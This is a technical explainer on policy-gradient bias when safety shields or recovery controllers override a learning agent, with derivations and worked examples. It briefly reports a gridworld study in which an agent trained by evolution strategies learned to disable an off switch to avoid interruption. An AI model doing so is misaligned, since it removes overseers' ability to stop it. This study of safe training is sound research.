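# Policy gradients under safety shields and recovery interventions in reinforcement learning

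## Policy gradients, shields and recovery policies

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. When the controller runs a physical machine, some errors cause damage. Engineers therefore often add a second mechanism that overrides the learner when harm looks close. For example, a filter might block a command to open the valve on a nearly full tank, or a backup controller might steady a robot that starts to tip. The override protects the machine, but part of the training data now comes from it. Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, assume that the policy being trained chose every action in its data. If something else chose some of them, the computed gradient may no longer point in a direction that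 improves the objective. Whether it does depends on how the override works and which objective is meant to improve.

### States, actions and returns

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a hot-water tank as its running example, and the definitions here use the same example. The *state* $s$ is the water level and the time since the inlet valve last switched. The *action* $a$ is to open or close the valve. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward* $r$, which in this example is higher when the heater uses less energy. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an ending or a time limit, and its record of states and actions is a *trajectory* $\tau$. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1: $R(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$.

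A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *main policy* $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the one being trained. Its adjustable parameters $\theta$ are typically the weights of a neural network. The main-policy return $J(\theta)$ is its expected return when it acts alone. When overrides are on, the main policy and the overriding mechanism together form a *mixed policy*, whose expected return is $J_{\text{mix}}(\theta)$. The two returns are different functions of $\theta$, and their gradients can have opposite signs.

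### The score-function gradient

Suppose for now that the main policy acts alone. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting-state probability $\rho$, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities $P$:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\rho(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The gradient of $J$ follows in one line:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\int R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

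The second step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. In the last step, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms remain because the starting state and the dynamics don't depend on $\theta$. Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that nobody needs to differentiate through the simulator or even know the dynamics. The estimator multiplies each episode's return by the summed gradients of the policy's log-probabilities and averages the results over several episodes. It is called REINFORCE and dates from Williams's work in 1992.

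The quantity $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the *score* of an action. It has one property that nearly everything later relies on, which is that its average is zero when the actions come from $\pi_\theta$ itself:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

A policy's score, the gradient of its log-probability, averages to zero over actions drawn from that policy. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, calls this the "expected grad-log-prob lemma" because it has no standard name. Suppose a policy opens a valve with probability $p$, where $p$ is the logistic function of a single parameter $\theta$. The score is $1-p$ for opening and $-p$ for closing, so its average is $p(1-p)-(1-p)p=0$. If another controller opens the valve with probability $q$ instead, the average of the same score is $q-p$,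 which is zero only when $q=p$.

The weight on the score at step $t$ can omit rewards from before step $t$. These rewards were fixed before the policy drew $a_t$, and the score averages to zero over that draw, so their product with the score is zero in expectation. For the same reason, the expected gradient estimate does not change if we subtract from the return a *baseline* $b(s_t)$, which depends on the state but not on the action.

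A baseline can greatly change the gradient estimate from a finite sample. Suppose the valve opens with probability one half, and the return is 101 after opening and 100 after closing. The true gradient is 0.25. A single episode gives an estimate of either 50.5 or −50. These average to 0.25, but neither is useful alone. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from the return makes both estimates exactly 0.25.

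*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states that a random baseline must be independent of the sampled action given the input. Some violations are mild. For example, using the average reward of a group of $G$ samples, including the sample in question, only multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$. A baseline that depends on whether a safety filter rejected the action also violates the condition, but it may do more than rescale the gradient.

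### Bias and variance

An estimator $\hat g$ of a gradient is random because the episodes are random. Its *bias* is the difference between its average over all possible batches and the true gradient, and its *variance* measures how far single batches scatter around that average. Averaging over $M$ independent episodes divides the variance by $M$ but does not change the bias. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) call bias more pernicious than variance because, even with unlimited data, it can stop an algorithm from converging or lead it to a solution that is not even a local optimum.

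An estimator can be unbiased for $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$ but badly biased for $\nabla J$, so calling it "unbiased" is incomplete without specifying which gradient it is meant to estimate.

### Critics, GAE and PPO

The usual baseline is the value function $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ onwards. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after first taking action $a$ in state $s$, the *advantage* $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average at that state. Weighting scores by advantages raises the probability of better-than-average actions and lowers the probability of the rest. The true $V$ is unknown, so a second network, the *critic*, learns to approximate it by regression on observed returns.

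A critic lets the algorithm replace a long, noisy sum of future rewards with a prediction. The one-step version is the temporal-difference residual $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, which equals the advantage on average if $V$ is right. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues' 2015 paper, adds up these residuals with decaying weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

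At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed discounted return minus $V(s_t)$. Critic errors then don't bias the estimate of the discounted policy gradient, but its variance is high. At $\lambda=0$ only one residual remains, so the variance is low, but the estimate is biased wherever the critic is wrong. On a cart-pole balancing task the best results came from $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99, so most users accept a little critic bias. Overrides create another problem, because a critic trained on returns from overridden episodes learns the value of the mixed policy.

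Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm into which most of the work on recovery policies plugs its changes. Plain REINFORCE throws each batch away after one update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted several updates from each batch, and so weighted each advantage by the ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t|s_t)},$$

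where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the parameters that collected the data. The objective is the average of $\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\big)$, typically with $\epsilon=0.2$. An action with a positive advantage earns nothing further once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage earns nothing further once its probability has fallen by 20%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Removing the clip gave −0.39.

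These formulas are *on-policy*: they hold for data collected by the current main policy or, in PPO's case, the main policy of a few updates ago. Gradients from trajectories of a different or past policy are biased, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, notes that PPO too discards its batch once the policy has moved away from the one that gathered it. PPO's ratio reweights old data towards the new policy, a form of importance sampling, but its denominator is the old main policy's probability for the recorded action, which is the wrong probability if a shield or a backup controller chose that action.

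### Why anyone intervenes, and with what

Schulman and colleagues calculated in 2015 that their simulated biped had learned to walk in the equivalent of 5.8 days of practice. They thought a real robot might plausibly do the same if it could be reset and kept from damaging itself, which is the hard part. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) aims to minimise the number of falls during training, because a fall that only requires a reset in simulation can destroy a real robot. Penalising bad actions does not solve this by itself, since the learner has to make the errors before it receives the penalties. The randomness of the policy does not solve it either, since in Lee's words it "supplies exploration, not a safety certificate."

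Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield, which blocks unsafe actions, before training starts, using a written safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. In one example, the agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The algorithm treats this as a game with 602 states in which the environment plays as an opponent. It finds every state from which the opponent could force a violation, and forbids any action that might lead to one of those states. The shield blocks opening the valve above level 93, because at level 94 three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would take the tank to 100.

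That guarantee is absolute, given a correct model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes a probabilistic shield for cases where no action is perfectly safe. This shield permits an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps stays under a threshold, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards.

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. In *pre-shielding*, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that does this with a Boolean mask at every training step. In *post-shielding*, the learner chooses freely and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, so the *proposed action*, which the main policy sampled, can differ from the *executed action*, which reached the environment.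 Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing algorithm, but Koenighofer and colleagues warn that it can break the association between an action and its reward. Alshiekh and colleagues had already proposed giving a replaced action either a punishment or the reward that its replacement earned. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

The meanings of "pre-shielded" and "post-shielded" vary somewhat across papers. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that pre-shielded agents outperform post-shielded ones, but its pre-shielded agents had the shield throughout training, while its post-shielded agents received it only afterwards. The result is therefore good evidence for training with the shield on, but weak evidence that masking unsafe actions works better than replacing them.

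**A projection onto a safe set.** When actions are continuous, such as speeds or motor torques, a filter can correct a proposal by the smallest possible amount:

$$a_{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{a\in C(s)}\lVert a-a_{\text{prop}}\rVert,$$

where $C(s)$ is the set of actions considered safe in state $s$. Say a cart is half a metre from a wall, and the filter allows at most 0.2 metres per second at that distance. A proposal of 0.1 passes unchanged. Proposals of 0.3 and 0.7 both come out as 0.2, and the environment cannot distinguish them. Control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe states, are a common way to define $C(s)$.

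**A recovery controller for a legged robot.** Some unsafe situations take more than one corrected action to fix. Daneshmand and colleagues train simulated walkers, including a model of the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They define a *safe region* by how far the body's height and tilt are from upright standing. The main policy walks while the robot is inside this region. When the robot leaves it, a separate *recovery policy*, trained beforehand only to stand and stabilise, takes over until the robot returns or falls. The recovery policy is deterministic because it always takes its mean action. On the simulated Ant, a four-legged benchmark robot, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. The *recovery rate* $\alpha$ is the share of training steps that the recovery policy controls.

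In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person oversee an agent learning Atari games for four hours and step in to prevent catastrophes. They then trained a model to imitate the person's decisions and take over the oversight. Where catastrophes were simple to recognise, this prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. They calculated that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour.

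### State-triggered and action-triggered overrides

The condition that triggers an override matters most for the policy gradient, more than how long the override lasts or how sophisticated it is.

A *state-triggered* override looks only at the state. The legged robot is the clean case. With $\mathcal R$ for the safe region and $\mu$ for the recovery policy,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a|s)=\begin{cases}\pi_\theta(a|s) & s\in\mathcal R\\ \mu(a|s) & s\notin\mathcal R.\end{cases}$$

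Outside the region, the formula for this policy does not contain $\theta$, so the recovery terms drop out of the derivation above just as the physics terms did. When differentiating, we can therefore treat the recovery policy as part of the environment. This gives the masked gradient, which keeps scores only from the steps the main policy controlled.

An *action-triggered* override looks at the proposed action as well. Post-shields and projections work this way. If $K(a|s,a')$ is the probability that the shield executes $a$ when the main policy proposes $a'$, then in the discrete case

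$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(a|s)=\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'|s)\,K(a|s,a').$$

Now the sum depends on $\theta$, even at states where the shield fires. Suppose a car's policy brakes with probability 0.2, coasts with 0.3 and accelerates with 0.5, and the shield turns acceleration into braking. The car then brakes with probability 0.7, but the score of braking under $\pi_\theta$ is the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(\text{brake})$, where $\pi_\theta(\text{brake}) = 0.2$. An update to $\theta$ also changes how often the shield fires in that state, which cannot happen with a state-triggered rule.

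Pre-shielding can be treated mathematically as action-triggered, even though its mask depends only on the state, because the main policy still chooses among the remaining actions. If the learner rescales their probabilities to sum to one, the effect is the same as sampling repeatedly from $\pi_\theta$ until a safe action comes up. The action distribution therefore still depends on $\theta$ at every masked state with more than one safe action.

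An override is state-triggered only if it meets two conditions. First, the state must include any memory the override uses. The tank shield, for example, counts the seconds since the valve last moved, so Alshiekh and colleagues feed the shield's internal state to the learner. Second, the trigger itself must not depend on $\theta$, as it would if the safe region were redrawn at every step from the main policy's own probabilities.

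The usual kind of single-step projection doesn't fit the set-up of Daneshmand and colleagues, although they describe single-step projection as an instance of it. Their theorem requires the overriding action to have a distribution that doesn't depend on $\theta$, but a projection starts from the action the main policy proposed. Multi-step recovery isn't automatically state-triggered. If a controller takes over for fifty steps because the main policy proposed one unsafe action, it is action-triggered at the moment it takes over.

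## What an override does to the training data, and how naive updates go wrong

When the legged robot tips out of its safe region, the main policy still samples an action $a'$, but the program discards it and sends the recovery policy's action $a$ to the motors. After the robot moves and receives a reward, the program records the step for the next update. PPO uses a record containing the state, an action, the log-probability the action had when the policy sampled it, the reward and the critic's prediction. The program could record either $a'$ or $a$, and the choice can reverse the direction of training.

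### Four ways to log an overridden step

To score an action here means adding its score to the update, weighted by the return or the advantage. At an overridden step the program can do one of four things:

1. Score the executed action, storing $a$ with $\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$.
2. Score the proposed action, storing $a'$ with $\log\pi_\theta(a'|s)$.
3. Store a mismatched pair, the executed action $a$ with the proposed action's old log-probability.
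4. Score nothing at this step, but still count its reward in the return.

The mismatched pair is an easy bug to write. It occurs when the program samples an action, saves its log-probability, and then overwrites the action variable with the recovery policy's choice.

Daneshmand and colleagues tried all four choices. Their own method scores no action at recovery steps and stores the executed action's log-probability only for a separate imitation loss. Their PPO version of Recovery RL, a 2021 method that pairs a task policy with a learned recovery policy, stores the proposed action and its log-probability. The other two choices appear in their ablations, which change or remove one part of the method.

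### A two-state example

A small example shows the effect of these choices. The main policy picks "fast" with probability $p$ and "slow" otherwise, where $p$ is the logistic function of a single parameter $\theta$ and currently equals 1/2. There are two states, and $p$ is the same in both, much as a neural network uses the same weights in every state. In state $s_1$, "slow" ends the episode with reward 1, and "fast" leads to $s_2$ with no immediate reward. State $s_2$ is outside the safe region, so the recovery policy acts there and always plays "slow", which ends the episode with reward 2.

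The mixed-policy return is $J_{\text{mix}}=(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot 2=1+p$. Since $dp/d\theta=p(1-p)$, its gradient is $+0.25$. Training for $J_{\text{mix}}$ should therefore make "fast" more likely.

The score is $1-p=0.5$ for "fast" and $-p=-0.5$ for "slow". Each entry below is the sum of an episode's scores multiplied by the episode's return, with no baseline.

| Episode | Probability | Return | Executed action scored | Proposed action scored | Nothing scored at $s_2$ |
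|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slow" at $s_1$ | 1/2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "fast" at $s_1$, proposes "slow" at $s_2$ | 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "fast" at $s_1$, proposes "fast" at $s_2$ | 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Variance | | | 0.0625 | 1.0625 | 0.5625 |

Scoring the executed action gives a gradient with the right magnitude but the wrong sign. In every episode that reaches $s_2$, the main policy's "fast" contributes $+0.5$ and the recovery policy's "slow" contributes $-0.5$. These cancel, so the higher-return episodes have no effect on $\theta$. The update comes only from the "slow" episodes, which make "slow" more likely.

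More data would not fix the executed-action update, because the error is in its expected value. For general $p$, that value is $p(1-p)-2p^2=p(1-3p)$, which is positive below $p=1/3$ and negative above it. Training therefore settles at $p=1/3$, where $J_{\text{mix}}$ is 4/3, even though $J_{\text{mix}}$ approaches 2 as $p$ approaches 1. The executed-action estimate also has the lowest variance of the three, so monitoring gradient noise would not reveal the error.

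The mismatched pair also gives $-0.25$ here because both actions have the same probability at $p=1/2$, so substituting one log-probability for the other changes nothing. With continuous actions, the mismatched pair behaves very differently because of PPO's ratios.

### Why scoring the executed action is biased

Consider a state $s$ outside the safe region, where the recovery policy draws its action from $\mu(\cdot|s)$. Let $Q_{\text{mix}}(s,a)$ be the expected return after executing $a$ in $s$ with overrides on from then on. With a baseline $b(s)$, the executed-action update contributes on average

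$$\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big(Q_{\text{mix}}(s,a)-b(s)\big).$$

The correct contribution to $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$ is zero because $\theta$ has no influence on what the system does in $s$, so the whole expression is bias. The masking theorem in the next section makes this precise.

If the recovery policy is deterministic and there is no baseline, the sum has a single term, $Q_{\text{mix}}(s,\mu(s))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\mu(s)|s)$, where $\mu(s)$ is the recovery action. This is an imitation update weighted by the return, so it pushes the main policy towards the recovery action when returns are positive and away from it when they are negative.

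The size of that push depends on any constant added to the rewards, which ought not to matter. If we add 10 to both final rewards in the example, the returns become 11 and 12. The true gradient is still 0.25, but the executed-action update falls to $-2.75$. At a step the main policy controls, such an offset would only add noise. The average score over the recovery policy's actions generally isn't zero, so a baseline at a recovery step changes the expected update as well as its variance.

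The biased term harms the policy at $s_1$ only because the two states share a parameter. With a separate parameter for each state, it would change only the main policy's probabilities at $s_2$, which don't affect $J_{\text{mix}}$ while the recovery policy is in charge there. Neural networks share nearly all their parameters across states, so in practice they have little of this protection.

### Why scoring the proposed action is unbiased for the mixed-policy return

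Under a state-triggered override, scoring an action that never ran gives an unbiased estimate of $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$.

Take a step $t$ at which $s_t$ is outside the safe region. The main policy draws $a'_t$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t)$. The recovery policy draws the executed action from $\mu(\cdot|s_t)$ without looking at $a'_t$, and the trigger doesn't look at it either. Given the history $h_t$ up to and including $s_t$, the return $G_t$ from this step onwards is therefore independent of $a'_t$, and the expectation of the product splits:

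$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'_t|s_t)\,G_t\mid h_t\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'_t|s_t)\mid s_t\big]}_{=\,0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[G_t\mid h_t\big]=0.$$

The first factor is zero because $a'_t$ was sampled from $\pi_\theta$, so recovery steps add nothing on average. At safe steps the proposed and executed actions are the same, so the estimator has the same mean as one that omits the score terms from recovery steps. Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$ doesn't change the argument.

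The same result follows if we treat the recovery policy as part of the environment, so that the main policy's action has no effect in some states.

Daneshmand and colleagues attribute the bias in on-policy updates to this relabelling, in which the buffer records the proposed action at recovery steps. They accept it for Recovery RL's original Q-learning but say it causes bias in a policy-gradient method. That claim is too strong for a state-triggered override. Their PPO port stores the proposed action with its own log-probability, and the proof covers that case. The port performed badly, but variance and critic error could explain this without any bias in the scores. Their masked gradient with a learned critic also failed on the simulated Ant.

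PPO's clipping slightly disturbs the cancellation. On the first pass over a batch, every ratio is 1, so the proof holds. On later passes, clipping removes some proposed actions from the average. The remaining terms can only pull the policy back towards the one that collected the batch, because the advantage is independent of the proposal and the ratio's average over proposals is 1.

The main problem is noise. In the example, the meaningless score at $s_2$ adds 0.5 to the variance, nearly doubling it. Daneshmand and colleagues report that an average recovery on the Ant lasted 159 steps, and each of those steps would add a term that averages to zero but is multiplied by a return. A good baseline removes much of this noise. In the example, subtracting 2 at $s_2$ removes all the extra variance because the return from there is always 2.

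The proof also requires that the discarded proposal have no later effect. The observation for the simulated Go1 robot includes the previous action, and a program could mistakenly record the proposed action there during recovery. The proposal would then affect the main policy's first observation after it regains control. Scoring proposed actions would still give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$ for that system, but an estimator that scores nothing during recovery would miss part of the gradient.

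### How far a good critic repairs executed-action scoring

Suppose the baseline is the exact value function of the mixed policy, $V_{\text{mix}}(s)=\sum_a\mu(a|s)\,Q_{\text{mix}}(s,a)$. If the recovery policy is deterministic, this sum also has just one term, so

$$A_{\text{mix}}(s,\mu(s))=Q_{\text{mix}}(s,\mu(s))-V_{\text{mix}}(s)=0.$$

The recovery action is the only action taken in an override state, so the critic's value for that state is the action's expected return. The weight on the action's score therefore averages to zero, which removes the bias. In the example, the critic predicts 2 at $s_2$, the return is 2, and the executed-action update becomes $+0.25$. Random transitions make the individual weights noisy but don't change their average. With an exact critic, the result holds for any setting of $\lambda$ in generalised advantage estimation.

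The claim by Daneshmand and colleagues that intervention biases every update towards the recovery policy's behaviour therefore has exceptions. It is still a reasonable warning, because the cancellation is fragile.

If the critic predicts $c$ at $s_2$ instead of 2, the expected update computed from full returns is $0.25-0.25(2-c)=0.25(c-1)$. At $c=1$ the update is zero, and below 1 it has the wrong sign. A newly initialised critic usually predicts values close to zero, so the expected update starts near $-0.25$, its value with no baseline.

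Continuous actions make this worse. For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation $\sigma$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $z/\sigma$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the action and the mean. The policy's own samples mostly have $z$ between $-2$ and 2. A recovery action might have a $z$ of 20, since stopping a fall requires very different actions from running. The update then multiplies any critic error at that step by a derivative at least ten times larger than for most of the policy's own samples.

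A stochastic recovery policy brings the bias back even if the critic is perfect. Let the recovery policy play "slow" with probability 0.9 and "fast" with probability 0.1, and let "fast" at $s_2$ earn nothing. Then $V_{\text{mix}}(s_2)=1.8$, and the true gradient is $0.25\times(1.8-1)=0.2$. The advantages at $s_2$ are $0.2$ for "slow" and $-1.8$ for "fast", so the executed-action update gains an extra

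$$0.5\times\big[0.9\,(-0.5)(0.2)+0.1\,(0.5)(-1.8)\big]=-0.09.$$

The estimate is 0.11, a little over half the correct value. In general, the remaining error is the covariance between the score and $Q_{\text{mix}}$ over the recovery policy's actions. This term pushes the main policy towards the recovery actions that turned out better. That may be sensible to learn, but it is not part of $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$.

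### PPO ratios that explode or vanish

PPO's clip is meant to limit the effect of the ratio of new to old probability when it falls below 0.8 or rises above 1.2, but the clip can fail on recovery steps.

Start with the executed action and its own log-probability. On the first pass the ratio is exactly 1, whatever the action. Now let an update move the policy's mean by $\delta$ standard deviations towards an action that was $z$ standard deviations away. For a one-dimensional Gaussian,

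$$\log\rho=z\delta-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2.$$

With $\delta=0.1$, an ordinary action at $z=1$ has a ratio of 1.10, which is inside the clipping range, while a recovery action at $z=20$ has a ratio of 7.4. The Go1 has 12 joints, and if all of them are at $z=20$, the product of their ratios is about $2.5\times10^{10}$. A shift of the same size in the other direction gives a product of about $4\times10^{-11}$.

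Changes in $\sigma$ are even more dangerous. Raising $\sigma$ by 1% multiplies each joint's density at $z=20$ by about 51. Daneshmand and colleagues use a single learned $\sigma$ per action dimension for all states, so an update made at a safe state can cause this increase at every recovery step in the batch.

PPO's clip limits the effect of a large ratio only when the advantage is positive, in which case a ratio above 1.2 gives no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the minimum in PPO's objective selects the unclipped product, and the loss grows in proportion to the ratio. When Daneshmand and colleagues removed the mask from their method and changed nothing else, the policy-gradient loss reached $10^7$, compared with about $10^{-3}$ in masked runs. The increase developed over the first 100,000 to 600,000 steps, which is consistent with ratios that start at 1 and drift.

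The mismatched pair fails in the opposite direction. Its ratio divides the probability of the executed recovery action by the old probability of the proposed action. The proposed action is a typical sample and the recovery action is far out in the tail, so the ratio is close to zero from the start. If the advantage is positive, the gradient is multiplied by this ratio, and if it is negative, the clip removes the gradient. The bug therefore acts as an accidental mask, and Daneshmand and colleagues found that the variant with the bug trained normally.

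This protection is unreliable because it lasts only as long as the two policies act differently, and it weakens as the main policy learns to behave like the recovery policy. In the two-state example, where both actions are equally likely, there is no protection.

A recovery policy differs from the learned policy on purpose, but a much milder, unintended mismatch occurs in large language models. Training systems often generate text with a fast serving program and compute gradients with a separate training program, and rounding differences give the same weights slightly different output probabilities. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) shows that sampling under one program and scoring under the other biases the policy gradient. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, before any weight had changed, the ratio between the two programs' probabilities differed from 1 by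 more than 0.05 on 11.5% of sampled tokens. A difference of 0.05 is a quarter of PPO's usual clipping range.

### Score bias, critic error and a changed objective

Papers and engineers often call all of these problems "bias", but they need different fixes. The two-state example can produce $-0.25$ in several unrelated ways.

One problem is the score bias already described, where the program scores actions that the main policy didn't choose. Either scoring the proposed action instead or omitting the score term for overridden steps fixes this bias.

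Critic error can give the same number even when the scores are handled correctly. If the program scores nothing at $s_2$ but estimates advantages with $\lambda=0$, the critic's prediction $c$ replaces the reward the recovery policy goes on to earn. The expected update is then $0.25(c-1)$, which is $-0.25$ when the critic predicts zero. At $p=1/2$ this is the same formula as for executed-action scoring with full returns, so we can't tell from the number alone which mistake produced it. Setting $\lambda=1$ separates the two, because it removes the critic's effect on the average update when the program scores nothing at $s_2$ but leaves the executed-action error in place.

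Setting rewards to zero during recovery changes the objective rather than introducing an estimation error. In the example, the return becomes $1-p$, and its gradient is exactly $-0.25$. A better critic or cleaner score would not change this, because the estimate is already correct for that return. Daneshmand and colleagues set per-step rewards to zero during recovery but report results using the original task reward. Their gradient is therefore unbiased for the mixed-policy return computed with the zeroed rewards, but not necessarily for the return they report.

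The main policy's own return $J$ is another objective, and executed-action scoring does not estimate its gradient. If "fast" at $s_2$ would have earned nothing, the executed-action update and $\nabla J$ are both $-0.25$ at $p=1/2$, but at $p=0.3$ the update is $+0.03$ and $\nabla J$ is $-0.042$.

Value-based methods behave differently from policy gradients. Q-learning, for example, learns a value for each action in each state. Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Q-learning converges to the best policy for the environment without overrides if it learns from executed actions. If it learns from proposed actions instead, the override becomes part of the environment and Q-learning takes account of it. Both objectives are legitimate, but a policy gradient computed with executed actions correctly optimizes neither.

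Their gridworld experiments show the difference in objective. In one, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. The agent trained with Q-learning on executed actions left the switch alone, while the agent trained with evolution strategies, which search directly for policies with a higher total reward, learned to disable it. In another, drinking whisky gave a small reward but made later actions partly random. The Q-learning agent drank it, and the evolution strategies agent avoided it.

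The theorem requires every action to keep occurring in every state. A deterministic recovery policy breaks this condition. In the two-state example, "fast" never runs at $s_2$, so Q-learning from executed actions never learns its value there.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, record both the proposed and the executed action. When their shield rejects a proposal, the algorithm sets the rejected action's target value to zero, then updates the executed action's value from the reward it earned. Under their assumptions, which include non-negative rewards, the values converge to the best obtainable using only actions the shield permits. If every reward were negative, the zero target would make rejected actions look attractive. They list policy-gradient methods as future work.

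They object that the way Recovery RL records training data lets the learner keep proposing unsafe actions. An unbiased gradient for $J_{\text{mix}}$ has the same weakness. In the two-state example, it drives $p$ towards 1, so the agent learns to leave the safe region in every episode because the recovery policy collects more reward there.

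## Recovery triggered by the state: the masked policy gradient

In the two-state example, omitting the score term at the overridden step gave the correct gradient of the mixed-policy return. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the same holds for any recovery policy that takes over on a fixed set of states. Their estimator, the masked gradient, omits the score terms at those states but keeps the full return, including rewards received while the recovery policy was acting.

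### The theorem

Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of states in which the main policy acts. For the legged robot this is the safe region. In every other state the action comes from a recovery policy $\mu$, which may be random or deterministic. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta^{\text{mix}}}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal M}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

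where the average runs over episodes collected with the recovery policy switched on. The estimator is unbiased for the gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$, not for the gradient of $J$. The quality of the recovery policy makes no difference to this. If every recovery ends in a fall, the formula gives the gradient of a return that includes those falls.

### Why it holds

At each step, a trajectory's probability picks up a factor for the action, and that factor belongs to whichever controller acted:

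$$p_\theta^{\text{mix}}(\tau)=\rho(s_0)\prod_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal M}\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\prod_{t:\,s_t\notin\mathcal M}\mu(a_t|s_t)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

Only the first product contains $\theta$, so $\nabla\log p$ is the sum of the scores from that product. Substituting this sum into the identity $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, multiplying by $R(\tau)$, and integrating over trajectories gives the theorem.

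The split into two products works because the trigger depends on the state alone. The states in a recorded trajectory then settle which controller acted at each step, whatever the value of $\theta$. (Action-triggered shields generally fail this condition, so the theorem does not cover them.)

The boundary of $\mathcal M$ must not depend on $\theta$ either. Daneshmand and colleagues move the boundary during training; on the Ant, the permitted distance from upright standing grows from 0.01 to about 0.4. But this distance depends on the number of updates, not on $\theta$, and stays constant while the robot collects a batch. Each update therefore uses an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$ at the current distance, although the objective changes slightly from one update to the next.

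The second product drops out because $\mu$ does not depend on $\theta$. If the recovery network shared layers with the main policy, $\mu$ would depend on $\theta$, and the formula would be missing a term for the shared weights.

A deterministic recovery policy seems to cause trouble when actions are continuous. It puts all its probability on a single point, so it has no density, and $\mu(a_t|s_t)$ is not an ordinary number. Comparing two parameter settings avoids the problem. Under $\theta'$ and $\theta$ the recovery policy behaves identically in any given state, so its factors cancel in the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities:

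$$\frac{p_{\theta'}^{\text{mix}}(\tau)}{p_\theta^{\text{mix}}(\tau)}=\prod_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal M}\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The return under $\theta'$ is the average, over trajectories from $\theta$, of this ratio times $R(\tau)$. Differentiating the ratio with respect to $\theta'$ at $\theta'=\theta$, where it equals 1, gives the sum of scores again. We never need to evaluate $\mu$ because it cancels in the ratio. It does not cancel in importance sampling from the mixed policy to the main policy alone, which is why deterministic recovery is a problem there.

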